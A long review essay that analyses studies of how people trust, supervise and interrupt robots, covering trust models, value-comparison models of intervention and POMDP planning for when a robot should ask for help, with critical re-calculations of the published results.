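Here *G* is close to a tenth of the percentage score on the tracking task, and *d* lies between 6.38 and 7.47, depending on ball speed, whether the robot asked for help, and whether the previous experience was good. Less than a fifth of engagement carries over from one trial to the next, whereas trust changes slowly. Ball speed has the largest effect on *d*. A slow ball raises it by 0.5 to 0.9, while a request for help usually raises it by about 0.2.

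This makes the measure hard to interpret. People score higher with a slow ball because it is easier to follow, and they may well have more attention to spare for the robot, but the model treats the higher score as greater engagement with the ball. Mangalindan and Srivastava also suggest that distrust makes people watch the robot and neglect the ball. If so, the tracking score partly measures trust, and the model may attribute some of trust's effect to engagement.

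The choice model is the logistic function introduced earlier, with the score for a hard pick given by

$$s = 0.20 \times \text{trust} + 0.40 \times \text{engagement} - 2.7.$$

With trust at 7 and engagement at 8, the score is 1.4 + 3.2 − 2.7 = 1.9, and the reliance probability is about 0.87. With trust at 3 and engagement at 4, the score is 0.6 + 1.6 − 2.7 = −0.5, and the probability is about 0.38. If trust alone falls to 3, the probability is 0.75, and if engagement alone falls to 4, it is 0.57. On easy picks, the weights are 0.09 and 0.08, with a constant of 3.6, so the probability stays above 0.98 in all four cases.

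A single failure reduces reliance less in the continuous model than in the two-level model. In the continuous model, a failed hard pick lowers trust from 7 to about 6, which reduces the reliance probability on the next hard pick from 87 to 85 per cent if engagement stays at 8. In the earlier example from the two-level model, a hard failure reduced it from 84 to 72 per cent. The two-level model can represent a loss of trust only as a jump to a state in which people interrupt more than half of hard picks. The continuous model follows people's ratings, which moved little. Its participants also had a second task, and their interruption rate was 0.095, compared with 0.173 in an earlier study without the second task. Mangalindan and Srivastava think divided attention may be the reason, but there were only 11 participants, and they were not the same people as in the earlier study.

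### Differences between supervisors

Both shelf-picking models assume that all supervisors respond to the same event in the same way. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) compares models fitted to individuals, to groups of similar people and to everyone together.

The 51 participants supervised a simulated ring of robots searching a square region for 30 survivors. Widening the ring covered ground faster but made detection less reliable. Participants could intervene by changing the width, and they also did subtractions as a second task. Whenever their trust rose or fell, they pressed a button to report the change in steps of 5 percentage points. If 45 seconds passed without a report, the simulation paused to prompt them for one.

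The researchers used a *switched linear model*, which applies one linear equation when the robots find survivors faster than expected and another when they find survivors more slowly. A single linear equation, like the one in the continuous model above, has to apply the same weights to good and bad performance. The switched model can describe people whose trust falls quickly and recovers slowly, or the reverse.

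A clustering algorithm sorted participants by how much of their trust carried over from one moment to the next under good and bad performance. It put 59.2 per cent in a group Williams, Chapman and colleagues call ambivalent, 32.6 per cent in a pessimistic group that loses trust quickly and regains it slowly, and about 8 per cent in an optimistic group that does the reverse. These percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, so the optimistic group seems to have four people.

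The group names simplify the findings. In the ambivalent group, trust carries over almost equally in good and bad periods, but performance has nearly three times as much weight when it is below expectations. In the pessimistic group, the fitted weights on performance are negative, which would mean that finding survivors faster lowers trust, all else being equal. This is psychologically implausible and suggests that performance explained little about how those people's trust changed.

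The researchers fitted the models to each person's first session and tested them on the second. The model for the whole population had a larger worst-case error than the individual models. The pessimistic and optimistic group models did better than the individual models. Williams, Chapman and colleagues attribute this to overfitting in the individual models, because some people responded differently in their second session. However, the comparison probably favours the groups, because a group of four has fewer chances to include somebody unpredictable if each group's worst case covers only its own members.

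Sorting a new supervisor into one of a few types would still be much easier for a planner than fitting a complete model to them. But the types come from reported trust, and the intervention here was a change of width, not a decision to stop the robots. Whether the same types would differ in how often they interrupt is unknown.

### Apologies, explanations and denials

Robots can also try to restore trust by talking about their failures. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) fits a two-level model to data from an online experiment in which people sent a robot to deliver medicines in a hospital or steered it themselves. Participants also had to count coloured shapes that stood for pills. The researchers recruited 19 people, excluded three who did not seem to take the task seriously, and used 60 trials from each of the other 16.

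The robot succeeded 75 per cent of the time. After each failure it gave one of four kinds of message: a short explanation, such as having mixed up the room numbers; a longer explanation that also described a repair; an apology with a promise to do better; or a denial that blamed someone or something else. A differently named robot appeared on each trial, so the model assumes that a message from one robot affects trust in the next.

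| What happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Failure, short explanation | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| Failure, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Failure, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Failure, denial | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| Person steers the robot | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Participants with high trust sent the robot on all deliveries to one room and on 91 per cent of deliveries to several rooms. Those with low trust sent it about half the time for both kinds of delivery. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues conclude that denial best preserves high trust and a long explanation best restores it. They advise against denials that deceive people or shift blame from a robot that was at fault.

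The experiment is too small to support that ranking. Sixteen people completed 60 trials each, for a total of 960. Even if everyone had always sent the robot, there would have been only about 60 failures for each type of message, divided between high and low trust. The paper gives no standard errors. Every failure came with a message, so the experiment cannot show whether any message worked better than none. The long explanation also combined detail with news of a repair, and either could have caused its effect.

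The last row of the table may reflect habit more than a loss of trust. People in the high-trust state rarely chose to steer, so under the model, a run of manual deliveries implies a sudden switch to low trust. Someone who tends to stay in the same mode, as Gao and Lee's operators did, would produce the same run.

The scoring favoured steering the robot over sending it on its own. Participants earned 50 points when the robot succeeded and lost 100 when it failed, so sending it earned 12.5 points on average, while steering it themselves earned 30. The robot would have needed a success rate of about 87 per cent for sending it to earn as much. Judged by points, everyone who sent it was over-relying, unless they thought the effort they saved was worth at least 17.5 points. A message that kept trust high in this experiment therefore kept people making the lower-scoring choice.

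Other studies of repair have had mixed results. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes a construction robot that apologised with a sad face after planned failures. Average trust was 65.3 at the start, rose to 76.5 after a successful delivery, fell to about 57 after a failure, and recovered to 65.6 after the apology, regaining 44 per cent of the loss. In a second task, trust regained 38 per cent of the loss. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three failures. A two-level model cannot represent such a limit, because its chance of recovery is the same after the third failure as after the first.

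### What the records leave out

In the model by Mangalindan and colleagues, when the robot asks for help, the person takes over with probability 1, whatever their level of trust. Trials with a request therefore provide no direct evidence about reliance. In the data-collection experiments, this leaves less data about reliance but causes no bias, because the robot asked for help at random.

The gap becomes more serious once a planner uses the model. Suppose a robot always asks for help on hard picks when the supervisor's trust is low. Its record then includes hard attempts only at high trust, and supervisors rely on 94 per cent of those. An estimate of reliance on hard picks in general from that record would be 94 per cent instead of about 82. The robot could avoid this error by still attempting a small share of picks at random, though it would lose some points.

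When a supervisor interrupts the robot, the record does not show whether the robot would have succeeded. About three in four interruptions prevent a success if supervisors cannot tell which hard picks will fail, and a smaller share do if they can. The record looks the same in both cases, so it cannot show whether people's reliance was appropriate. In a simulated shop, researchers could find out by having a copy of the robot finish each interrupted pick where the supervisor cannot see it.

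The two-level model fills this gap by counting every interruption as a bad experience, on the grounds that the supervisor expected a failure. At low trust, supervisors interrupt 57 per cent of hard attempts and watch another 11 per cent fail, so about five in six of these bad experiences are interruptions. The 0.12 chance of regaining trust after a bad experience on a hard attempt therefore mostly reflects what happens after interruptions, and is weak evidence of how people with low trust react to seeing a failure. The continuous model avoids this problem by giving interruptions their own coefficient.

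### Whether the hidden state is trust

Baum-Welch finds two states that differ in how often people interrupt, and researchers label them high and low trust. To check these labels, Mangalindan and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust from 0 to 10 each time the robot had cleared a shelf, and did not use the ratings to fit the model. They paired each rating with the model's probability that trust was high at that moment, then fitted a logistic curve to the median probability for each rating value.

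The median estimated probability of high trust rises from 0.46 at a trust rating of 3 to 0.81 at a rating of 5, then stays between 0.86 and 0.88 for ratings from 6 to 10. Nobody gave a rating below 3. Mangalindan and colleagues conclude that the hidden state is "isomorphic" to reported trust, which would mean that the two match in structure. The medians support the weaker claim that people who report little trust tend to have a lower estimated probability of high trust, but the estimate hardly distinguishes a rating of 6 from a rating of 10. Individual estimates also varied widely in the middle of the scale.

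The delivery study found a better match. Its fitted curve rises from about 0.16 at a rating of 3 to 0.50 at 5 and 0.89 at 8, although the study averaged both quantities over three trials before comparing them.

Some agreement between the model's estimate and the supervisor's ratings was likely in any case. The model computes its estimate from the robot's successes, failures and requests and from the supervisor's interruptions, all of which the supervisor has just seen when giving a rating. Almost any running score that rises with successes and falls with failures would correlate with reported trust. A more informative test would be whether ratings help predict the next interruption once the robot's record is known.

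Xu found that, across the drone sessions, people's trust ratings were much more closely related to how often they had taken over than to how often the drone had failed, which supports the idea that interruptions carry information about trust. But participants went through each scenario twice, and although their trust ratings differed clearly between the two rounds, how often they took over did not change significantly. If interruptions depended only on trust and the situation, a clear change in trust should have changed the takeover rate too.

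Calling the hidden state "trust" makes no difference to predicting interruptions, since a planner needs only the probabilities. The name matters more when designers use the model to choose messages or actions meant to build trust. A change in the hidden state shows that people have become more willing to let the robot carry on. The reason may be a better opinion of the robot, but it may also be habit, boredom or a busier second task.

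## Models in which people interrupt when they expect to do better

A second family of models does not include a level of trust. In these models, supervisors compare the action they would take with the action they expect from the robot, and interrupt if their own seems better by more than the effort of stepping in. Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence is similar, but it uses overall ratings, whereas supervisors in these models make a new comparison in every situation.

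McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) took an early step toward such models in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*. They assumed that a supervisor has an internal model of how a robot moves and an idea of which situations are safe, and estimated which situations the supervisor considers safe from records of when people intervened. Later models also included the value of each action and the effort of taking over.

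### The MILE formula

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the example of a household robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. People are likely to interrupt if the jar is glass and they expect the robot to hit it. They are less likely to interrupt if the jar is plastic, because a collision would do less harm. People have to decide before they see what the robot does, so the model includes their prediction of its action, called the *mental model*.

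The value of an action, written *Q*, is the total reward that a person can expect after taking it. MILE (Model-based Intervention Learning) treats the supervisor as a *noisy expert*, who chooses each action with a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*Q*</sup>. If going round the jar is worth 0 and going straight on is worth −1.5, the noisy expert goes round with a probability of 0.82. The mental model gives a probability for each action the robot might take, and the average value of those actions is what the person expects from the robot. The probability of an interruption is then

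$$P(\text{interrupt}) = \Phi(Q_{\text{own}} - Q_{\text{expected}} - c),$$

where *c* is the effort of stepping in. The function Φ, known from *probit* models, is the chance that a random draw from a standard bell curve falls below the number in brackets. It has almost the same shape as the logistic function. In effect, the person judges the gap in value with some random error and interrupts if the judged gap is larger than *c*.

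Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight on has an even chance of knocking the jar off. The penalty is 3 points for a broken glass jar, 0.5 for a dropped plastic one, and zero for going round.

| Jar | What the person expects | Value gap | Probability if *c* = 1 | Probability if *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | Robot goes straight on | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Glass | Robot goes round, four times in five | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
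| Plastic | Robot goes straight on | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

These figures assume the person would go around the jar. A noisy expert would sometimes go straight too, and would then have little reason to interrupt. Averaging over both choices lowers the first probability from 0.69 to 0.59.

### Learning from interruptions and from their absence

Korkmaz and Bıyık use the formula to improve a robot's policy. The robot has no access to the values, but it can calculate differences in value from the noisy expert's choices. In the jar example, the natural logarithms of the probabilities 0.82 and 0.18 differ by 1.5, which is also the difference in value. They can therefore replace the values with probabilities and train two neural networks. The policy network estimates what the person would do, and the other estimates what the person expects the robot to do.

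Training reduces two equally weighted errors. The first is the error in predicting whether the person interrupted at each step, and reducing it changes both networks. The second is larger when the policy network assigns a lower probability to the actions the person took after interrupting, and reducing it changes only the policy network. The researchers then discard the mental model, and the robot acts on the trained policy.

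Steps without an interruption also contribute to the training. Suppose the robot considers two possibilities equally likely: the person expects it to do as well as they would, or worse by 1.5. With *c* = 1, the person lets the robot carry on with a probability of 0.84 in the first case and 0.31 in the second. One step without an interruption therefore raises the probability of the first case from 50 to 73 per cent. If stepping in takes more effort, with *c* = 3, the same step raises it only to 52 per cent, because the person would probably have let the robot carry on in either case.

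The value of *c* therefore matters a great deal, but Korkmaz and Bıyık set it by hand instead of measuring anyone's effort. They also adjusted the standard deviation of the bell curve for each task. On their real robot they used *c* = 70 and a standard deviation of 100, which gives a 24 per cent chance of an interruption even when the value gap is zero. Such a setting is hard to interpret as the effort of picking up a controller.

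### How well MILE worked

Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE in simulation, on landing a spacecraft and on using a robot arm to open a drawer, insert a peg and press a button. They compared it with five other methods, including copying the corrections, giving corrections extra weight in training, and penalising the robot for being interrupted. After a single round of training, MILE came first or tied for first on all four tasks. In a longer test on the drawer and peg tasks, MILE matched the expert policy that had supplied the corrections after ten rounds of one attempt each, and then improved further.

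The simulated supervisors used MILE's own formula to decide when to interrupt, and the researchers had tuned *c* to keep interruptions below 30 per cent. The results therefore show that MILE learns efficiently from supervisors who fit its assumptions, but they do not show that people behave as MILE assumes.

In the next test, a real supervisor oversaw a real robot arm that had to push an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box. The arm's starting policy could not do this. MILE reached a success rate of 80 per cent after four rounds of three attempts each, while the methods based on imitation barely improved.

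Korkmaz and Bıyık then had ten participants supervise the same task to test how well MILE predicts interruptions. People were in control for about 30 to 40 per cent of the time, so always predicting "no interruption" would be right 60 to 70 per cent of the time. MILE predicted better than that, and better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. These were weak baselines, since the first ignores the situation and the second was trained on only a few attempts. The study did not compare MILE with a model based on trust or on the robot's recent progress.

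### What people respond to

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) examined when people step in. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained an expert policy for each task and used it to estimate the value of every action.

Compared with the best available action, the robot's current action was almost as good when people interrupted as when they did not. The robot's recent progress toward its goal distinguished the two situations better. People tended to interrupt after the robot stopped getting closer to the goal, and this held for every participant and task.

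Small delays add up, which helps to explain the difference. If each step of delay reduces the value of success by 1 per cent, one wasted step is hardly noticeable, but 30 wasted steps reduce the value by 26 per cent. A person may therefore tolerate each small error but still lose patience with the total delay.

Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this finding into a rule that assigns a higher probability to an interruption when recent progress falls below a threshold. On held-out records, it predicted 61 per cent of interruptions, compared with 45 per cent for a rule based on the quality of the current action. But only 17.5 per cent of the interruptions it predicted occurred, compared with 11.4 per cent for the other rule and 8.4 per cent for random guesses made as often as people interrupted. These figures imply that it predicted an interruption at about 29 per cent of moments, while people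 interrupted at about 8 per cent.

The finding counts against MILE's use of the present situation alone, but does not rule out that people compare values. Someone who has watched an arm push against the same edge for ten seconds may well expect it to keep pushing, which makes taking over look much better. MILE could represent this if its mental model used a longer history. Its networks take only the current step and the three before it as input, and Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues did not test MILE's formula on their records.

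Research on parents also suggests that people look beyond a single action. *When Bayesians take over* (Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) models a parent's decision to take over a child's task as a POMDP centered on the parent's belief about the child's chance of success. In such a model, waiting can be worthwhile because it gives the parent more information about whether the child needs help.

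In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) also argue that people take the robot's earlier movements into account. They used 3,585 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm placing shapes into coloured holes. A neural network better predicted whether and when people would step in when it was given seven features of the arm's motion than when it was given only a measure of efficiency. The comparison shows that people respond to more than efficiency, but it does not isolate the effect of earlier movements, because both versions of the network used data from the whole movement.

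### Whether people do better when they take over

In *Q-OIL*, the person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. This comparison used an expert policy, which may have underrated some corrections because a person might plan to grasp an object from the left when the expert would grasp it from the right. Even so, 30 per cent of the periods of human control left the robot further from its goal.

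People may still have expected to do better, which is all the formula requires. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 participants watch a simulated robot explore tunnels, with one chance per mission to redirect it. Novices stepped in earlier than more experienced people, but the robot then covered no more ground, on average, than it did when left alone. The novices who rated their confidence gave an average of 7 out of 10, about the same as the experts. The experts waited longer because they knew that the robot often freed itself. The value-comparison models can explain both groups' behavior if novices overrate their own action and experts have a better mental model of the robot. But there were only five experts, and having a single chance to intervene may have encouraged them to wait.

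In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 60 participants supervised a robot arm that would succeed without help in either 25 or 75 per cent of trials. They missed 11.3 per cent of necessary corrections with the poor robot and 2.8 per cent with the good one. When no correction was needed, they intervened in 2.0 per cent of attempts by the poor robot and 9.8 per cent by the good one. These results are harder to explain, because people who expect failure should step in more readily, whether the reason is low trust or a large value gap.

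The researchers suggest that people hold a capable robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Participants missed more corrections in the first half of the experiment than in the second, which is evidence against fatigue as an alternative explanation. Fatigue was a possibility because the poor robot needed correcting in about 48 of 64 trials, and tired people would find each correction more of an effort.

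Evidence for the effort term is also mixed. In the pilot study in *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), five of the ten participants weighed the effort of compensating for a robot's disturbances against the chance of a disturbance. The other five always compensated, however unlikely the disturbance was. A single value of *c* for everyone would describe neither group well.

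### Reaction delay

A person who decides to interrupt needs time to do it. In *Robot Learning on the Job*, Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022) found that operators took an average of about two seconds to respond to a robot's undesired behaviour, during which the robot performed about 15 actions. Their system, Sirius, therefore gives no weight in training to the 15 actions before each interruption. Each task had only one operator, so the delay may differ for other people or machines.

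Without such a correction, MILE makes its largest errors on the most informative actions, because it treats the actions during the delay as acceptable to the person, including the mistake that prompted the interruption.

A late interruption can also be deliberate. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) reports that experts supervising a simulated car sometimes failed to react in time, and sometimes saw a mistake developing but waited to see if the car would recover. The paper's model adds up the errors in a recent window and triggers an interruption when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the window is 30 steps long and the car makes an error of 0.1 at every step. A supervisor with a threshold of 1 interrupts after about ten steps, and one with a threshold of 2 after about twenty. A supervisor with a threshold of 4 never interrupts, because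 the total levels off near 3.

A delay in interrupting also affects what the robot learns. Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated walking robot on equal amounts of data from simulated supervisors with short and long delays. The average reward was 4,165 with short delays and 3,343 with long ones. Late corrections give the robot examples of how to escape from trouble, but fewer examples of how to avoid it.

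### How the predictions differ from those of trust models

After a failure, a trust-level model lowers the reliance probability in every situation, but more for hard picks than easy ones. A value-comparison model predicts a change only where the failure alters what the person expects. For example, if a robot drops a wet bottle, the supervisor may interrupt its next attempt to pick up a wet bottle but still let it pick up a dry box. MILE itself predicts no lasting change between training rounds, because the failure soon stops affecting its mental model. Researchers could compare the two families by deliberately introducing one kind of failure and recording whether people then interrupt unrelated picks more often.

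The two families also differ on new tasks. The two-level model by Mangalindan and colleagues uses reliance probabilities fitted to easy and hard picks under one set of rewards, so its predictions would stay the same if the penalty for a failed pick rose from 4 points to 8. A value-comparison model would predict more interruptions, because the average payoff from relying on a hard pick would fall from 1.25 points to 0.25. With *c* = 0 and a judgement error of one point, the interruption probability would rise from 11 to 40 per cent for a supervisor who knew the success rate. In principle, a fitted value-comparison model could therefore predict behaviour on a new task, but Korkmaz and Bıyık did not show this, because they trained new networks and adjusted *c* and the spread for each task.

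The model by Mangalindan and Srivastava accounts for distracted supervisors with a term for engagement, which raises the reliance probability on hard picks. MILE has no such term. Zhu and colleagues represent distraction as a higher threshold, and a higher *c* would have a similar effect in MILE. Raising either the threshold or *c* implies that a distracted person will still react if the mistake is serious enough. That may be true of someone who glances at the robot now and then, but a person who isn't looking will miss a falling glass jar as easily as a plastic one. Multiplying MILE's interruption probability by the probability that the person is looking would represent this better, but would require a separate measure of attention.

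## When to ask for help if trust is uncertain

Trust models and value-comparison models both give a planner the probability that the supervisor will let the next attempt go ahead. The planner must then decide whether that probability is high enough to act without asking. The shelf-picking robot is a good example because Mangalindan and colleagues published its payoffs, success rates and the policy they computed from them.

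### The one-step rule

Consider one pick and ignore everything after it. An attempt that the supervisor allows earns 7*p* − 4 points on average, where *p* is the robot's success rate, and a help request earns 1. With a reliance probability *r*, the robot should therefore attempt the pick when *r*(7*p* − 4) is more than 1, that is, when

$$r > \frac{1}{7p - 4}.$$

| Robot's success rate | Average points if allowed | Reliance probability needed |
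|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.90 | None is high enough |
| 75% (hard picks) | 1.25 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.60 | 0.63 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 0.43 |
| 97% (easy picks) | 2.79 | 0.36 |

The robot should never ask for help on easy picks, because even supervisors with low trust rely on it with a probability of 0.97, far above the 0.36 needed for it to proceed without asking. On hard picks the probability needed is 0.80. The fitted reliance probability is 0.94 at high trust and 0.43 at low trust, so whether the robot should ask depends on the supervisor's trust.

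If reliance stayed at 0.94 with high trust and 0.43 with low trust, trust would affect the decision only when the robot's success rate was between about 72 and 90 per cent. Below that range, the robot should ask for help even if trust is certainly high. Above it, the robot should attempt the pick even if trust is certainly low. The hard picks have a 75 per cent success rate, near the bottom of the range.

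### Keeping track of trust

The robot cannot see whether trust is high, so it must average over the two cases, using its belief *b* that trust is high:

$$r = 0.94\,b + 0.43\,(1 - b) = 0.43 + 0.51\,b.$$

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP as a Markov decision process plus a set of observations and the probability of each observation given the action and the state. In the shelf task, the robot knows every part of the state except trust. Apart from the known effects of events, its only evidence about trust is whether the supervisor relies on it or interrupts it when it attempts a pick.

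After each trial the robot should update its belief in two steps. It first uses Bayes' rule to take account of what the supervisor chose:

$$\tilde b = \frac{b\,P(\text{choice} \mid \text{high})}{b\,P(\text{choice} \mid \text{high}) + (1 - b)\,P(\text{choice} \mid \text{low})}.$$

It then allows for the effect of the trial on trust:

$$b' = \tilde b \times P(\text{high stays high}) + (1 - \tilde b) \times P(\text{low becomes high}).$$

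Kaelbling and colleagues show that a correctly updated belief contains everything in the history that is useful for planning, so the robot doesn't need to store the sequence of past picks.

The formula that Mangalindan and colleagues give for the belief leaves out the first step. It applies the transition probabilities to the old belief and makes no use of how likely the supervisor's choice was at each level of trust. For a robot that attempts a hard pick with a belief of 0.80, the two versions compare as follows:

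| What happens | Belief with both steps | Belief with the published formula |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor relies, robot succeeds | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Supervisor relies, robot fails | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Supervisor interrupts | 0.28 | 0.56 |

The published formula gives the same belief after an interruption as after a failure, because the model counts both as bad experiences. But an interruption is much stronger evidence of low trust, since supervisors with low trust interrupt hard attempts more than nine times as often as those with high trust, while a failure is weak evidence of what trust was beforehand. In this example, a robot using the published formula would start attempting hard picks again after about four requests for help, and a robot using both steps would do so after about seven.

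### Computing the policy

A policy for a POMDP names an action for every belief. Mangalindan and colleagues divided the range of beliefs into small intervals and used *value iteration*, which works backwards from the end of the task:

1. Suppose that only one trial remains. For each belief and each difficulty, the best action is the one that earns more points now, which is the one-step rule.
2. Suppose that two trials remain. The value of an action is the points it earns now plus 0.99 times the value, from step 1, of the beliefs it may lead to. Choose the better action for each belief.
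3. Continue with three trials, four trials and so on, until another trial hardly changes the values.

Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks for help on easy picks. On hard picks, it asks unless its estimated probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73. The latest experience affects the decision only by changing this probability.

With the fitted numbers, the belief starts at 0.82, so the robot begins by attempting hard picks. A run of successes takes the belief close to 1, and a failure or interruption on a hard pick then lowers it to about 0.67. Asking for help on one hard pick raises it to 0.71, and asking on a second raises it to 0.75, after which the robot tries again. A robot with a good record therefore asks for help on the next two hard picks after a failure or interruption on one. After a failure on an easy pick, which is rare, it asks on about seven. A designer could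 program almost the same behaviour with a counter and no model of trust.

### How much looking ahead adds

The one-step rule needs a reliance probability of 0.80 on hard picks. The robot reaches it when 0.43 + 0.51*b* = 0.80, which gives

$$b = \frac{0.80 - 0.43}{0.51} \approx 0.73.$$

The one-step rule gives the same threshold as value iteration, so planning over many trials left the policy practically unchanged. Mangalindan and colleagues say the robot asks for help at low trust to build trust and avoid interruptions. But under the one-step rule, which ignores trust building, the robot still asks in the same situations, so avoiding interruptions is enough to explain the policy.

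The future matters so little here for two reasons. First, high trust isn't worth much. Even when trust is certainly high, an attempt on a hard pick earns 1.175 points on average, only 0.175 more than asking. Second, the two actions have similar effects on trust. Starting from a belief of 0.73, the probability that trust is high becomes about 0.77 after a request and about 0.74 after an attempt, which slightly favours asking. But a successful attempt raises the belief to 0.90 or more, so the robot can attempt the next hard pick with more confidence. Both effects are small and roughly cancel.

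The threshold is also uncertain because the estimated probability of reliance at low trust, 0.43, has a standard error of 0.15. If the true probability is 0.28, the one-step threshold rises to 0.79, and if it is 0.58, the threshold falls to 0.61. These shifts are much larger than any that came from looking ahead, so more data on supervisors with low trust would improve the policy more than a better planning algorithm would.

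Looking ahead did make a difference in a nine-person pilot reported in *On Trust-aware Assistance-seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2023). A success earned 2 points, a failure lost 3, and the robot succeeded on 83 per cent of hard picks, so an allowed attempt was worth 1.15 points on average. The fitted reliance probabilities were 0.95 and 0.46. The one-step threshold for these numbers is about 0.84, but value iteration gave about 0.75, so the planner would attempt some picks at a small immediate loss.

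The reason seems to be that, in the pilot's model, a success on a hard pick always made trust high. At a belief of 0.75, attempting is worth about 0.05 points less than asking. But the attempt succeeds 69 per cent of the time, and the next hard attempt is then worth 0.09 points more than asking. The average gain of 0.06 points on the next pick outweighs the loss. The main study, with 33 usable records, estimated the chance that a hard success restores trust at 0.64 instead of 1, so the pilot probably overstated the benefit.

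### The test with people

Mangalindan and colleagues recruited 20 new participants to compare the trust-aware policy with a baseline that ignored trust. Each person supervised 20 easy and 20 hard picks under each policy, in random order. The researchers excluded two for the same kinds of inattention as before, leaving 18. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 with the baseline (t-test, *p* = 0.0007). The trust-aware robot collected more objects on its own, and participants interrupted it less often.

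The researchers used the MATLAB function ttest2 for this comparison. MathWorks' documentation, *ttest2*, describes a test for two independent samples, but the same 18 people produced both sets of scores. A paired test, which uses each person's difference between the two policies, would have been correct. The mistake probably didn't create the result. In the pilot, people who lost trust easily scored low under both policies, and a paired test is normally more sensitive when scores are correlated in this way.

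The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. The baseline never asked for help, because in the first experiment's data an attempt on a hard pick was worth 0.02 points more than a request. With about ten more interruptions in some 660 hard attempts, a request would have been worth more, and the baseline would have been a robot that asks on every hard pick.

If the first experiment's success and interruption rates had held, the policies would have averaged about these scores:

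| Policy | Easy picks | Hard picks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask (the baseline) | 56 | 20 | 76 |
| Ask on every hard pick | 56 | 20 | 76 |
| Never ask, and the supervisor never interrupts | 56 | 25 | 81 |

Always asking for help on hard picks would also have given steadier scores, because the result on those picks would not depend on luck or on the supervisor's trust. This policy's expected score of 76 points is about halfway between the two observed medians, so roughly half of the reported advantage might have come from asking more often, without estimating trust. The second experiment didn't test this policy, so the size of that contribution is unknown.

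The observed medians are also 15 points apart, which is further than the model predicts. If supervisors cannot tell which picks will fail, the most that any policy could average, shown in the last row of the table, is only 5 points above the baseline's expected score. The trust-aware median of 84 is above that maximum, so those participants probably saw more successes than the robot's long-run rates would produce, or foresaw some of the failures. The baseline's median of 69 is lower than expected, and would fit supervisors who let only about half of the hard attempts go ahead. A robot that never asks may well have reduced their trust more than the model allows for. The small *p*-value makes it likely that the trust-aware policy was better than never asking, but 15 points is probably an overestimate of the difference.

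The pilot did compare the trust-aware policy with a baseline that asked for help on every hard pick, because under the pilot's payoffs, asking was the better choice for a planner that ignored trust. The median was 57 with the trust-aware policy and 51 with the baseline. But only five people took part, and with the pilot's success rates, even a robot that nobody ever interrupted would have averaged about 51.

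Participants in the main test also answered 14 questions about trust before the experiment and after each policy. Answers about faults, such as how often the robot would malfunction, counted negatively, so the highest possible score was about 79. The average score was 44.0 at the start, 44.9 after the baseline and 50.7 after the trust-aware policy. The difference between the two policies was significant (*p* = 0.034), but the rise from the start to the trust-aware policy narrowly missed the usual cut-off (*p* = 0.055).

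People may have trusted the robot more because it asked for help, or because they saw fewer failures, since a robot that asks on some hard picks makes fewer risky attempts. A comparison with a robot that asked equally often but at random would have separated these two explanations.

### Learning how people respond at each level of autonomy

The shelf robot uses a model that researchers fitted in advance to a pool of other people. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, describe a machine that learns about its own supervisor while it works, and that has more options than attempting or asking. In their main example, it chooses an action together with one of four levels of autonomy:

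- With no autonomy, the person carries out the action.
- With verified autonomy, the machine needs approval before it starts.
- With supervised autonomy, it acts while a person watches and can interrupt.
- With unsupervised autonomy, nobody watches.

In the shelf task, a request for help corresponds to no autonomy, and an attempt by the robot corresponds to supervised autonomy. The robot cannot ask for approval, although giving approval would take the supervisor less effort than collecting the object by joystick.

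The machine's *feedback profile* estimates how likely the person is to approve, refuse or interrupt each action in each situation. The machine uses it to plan how to reach its goal with the least total effort, including the person's. For supervised autonomy, the calculation resembles the one-step rule, in that the machine considers what happens if the person lets it act and what happens if they take over, and weights each outcome by its probability. The plan covers the whole route to the goal, so a delivery robot may take a detour to avoid a road crossing where it would need help.

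A second component, the *autonomy profile*, lists the levels the machine may use in each situation. The machine can only learn whether a higher level would be more efficient by trying it, which could be dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore propose *gated exploration*, in which the machine must get a person's permission before trying a level the profile rules out.

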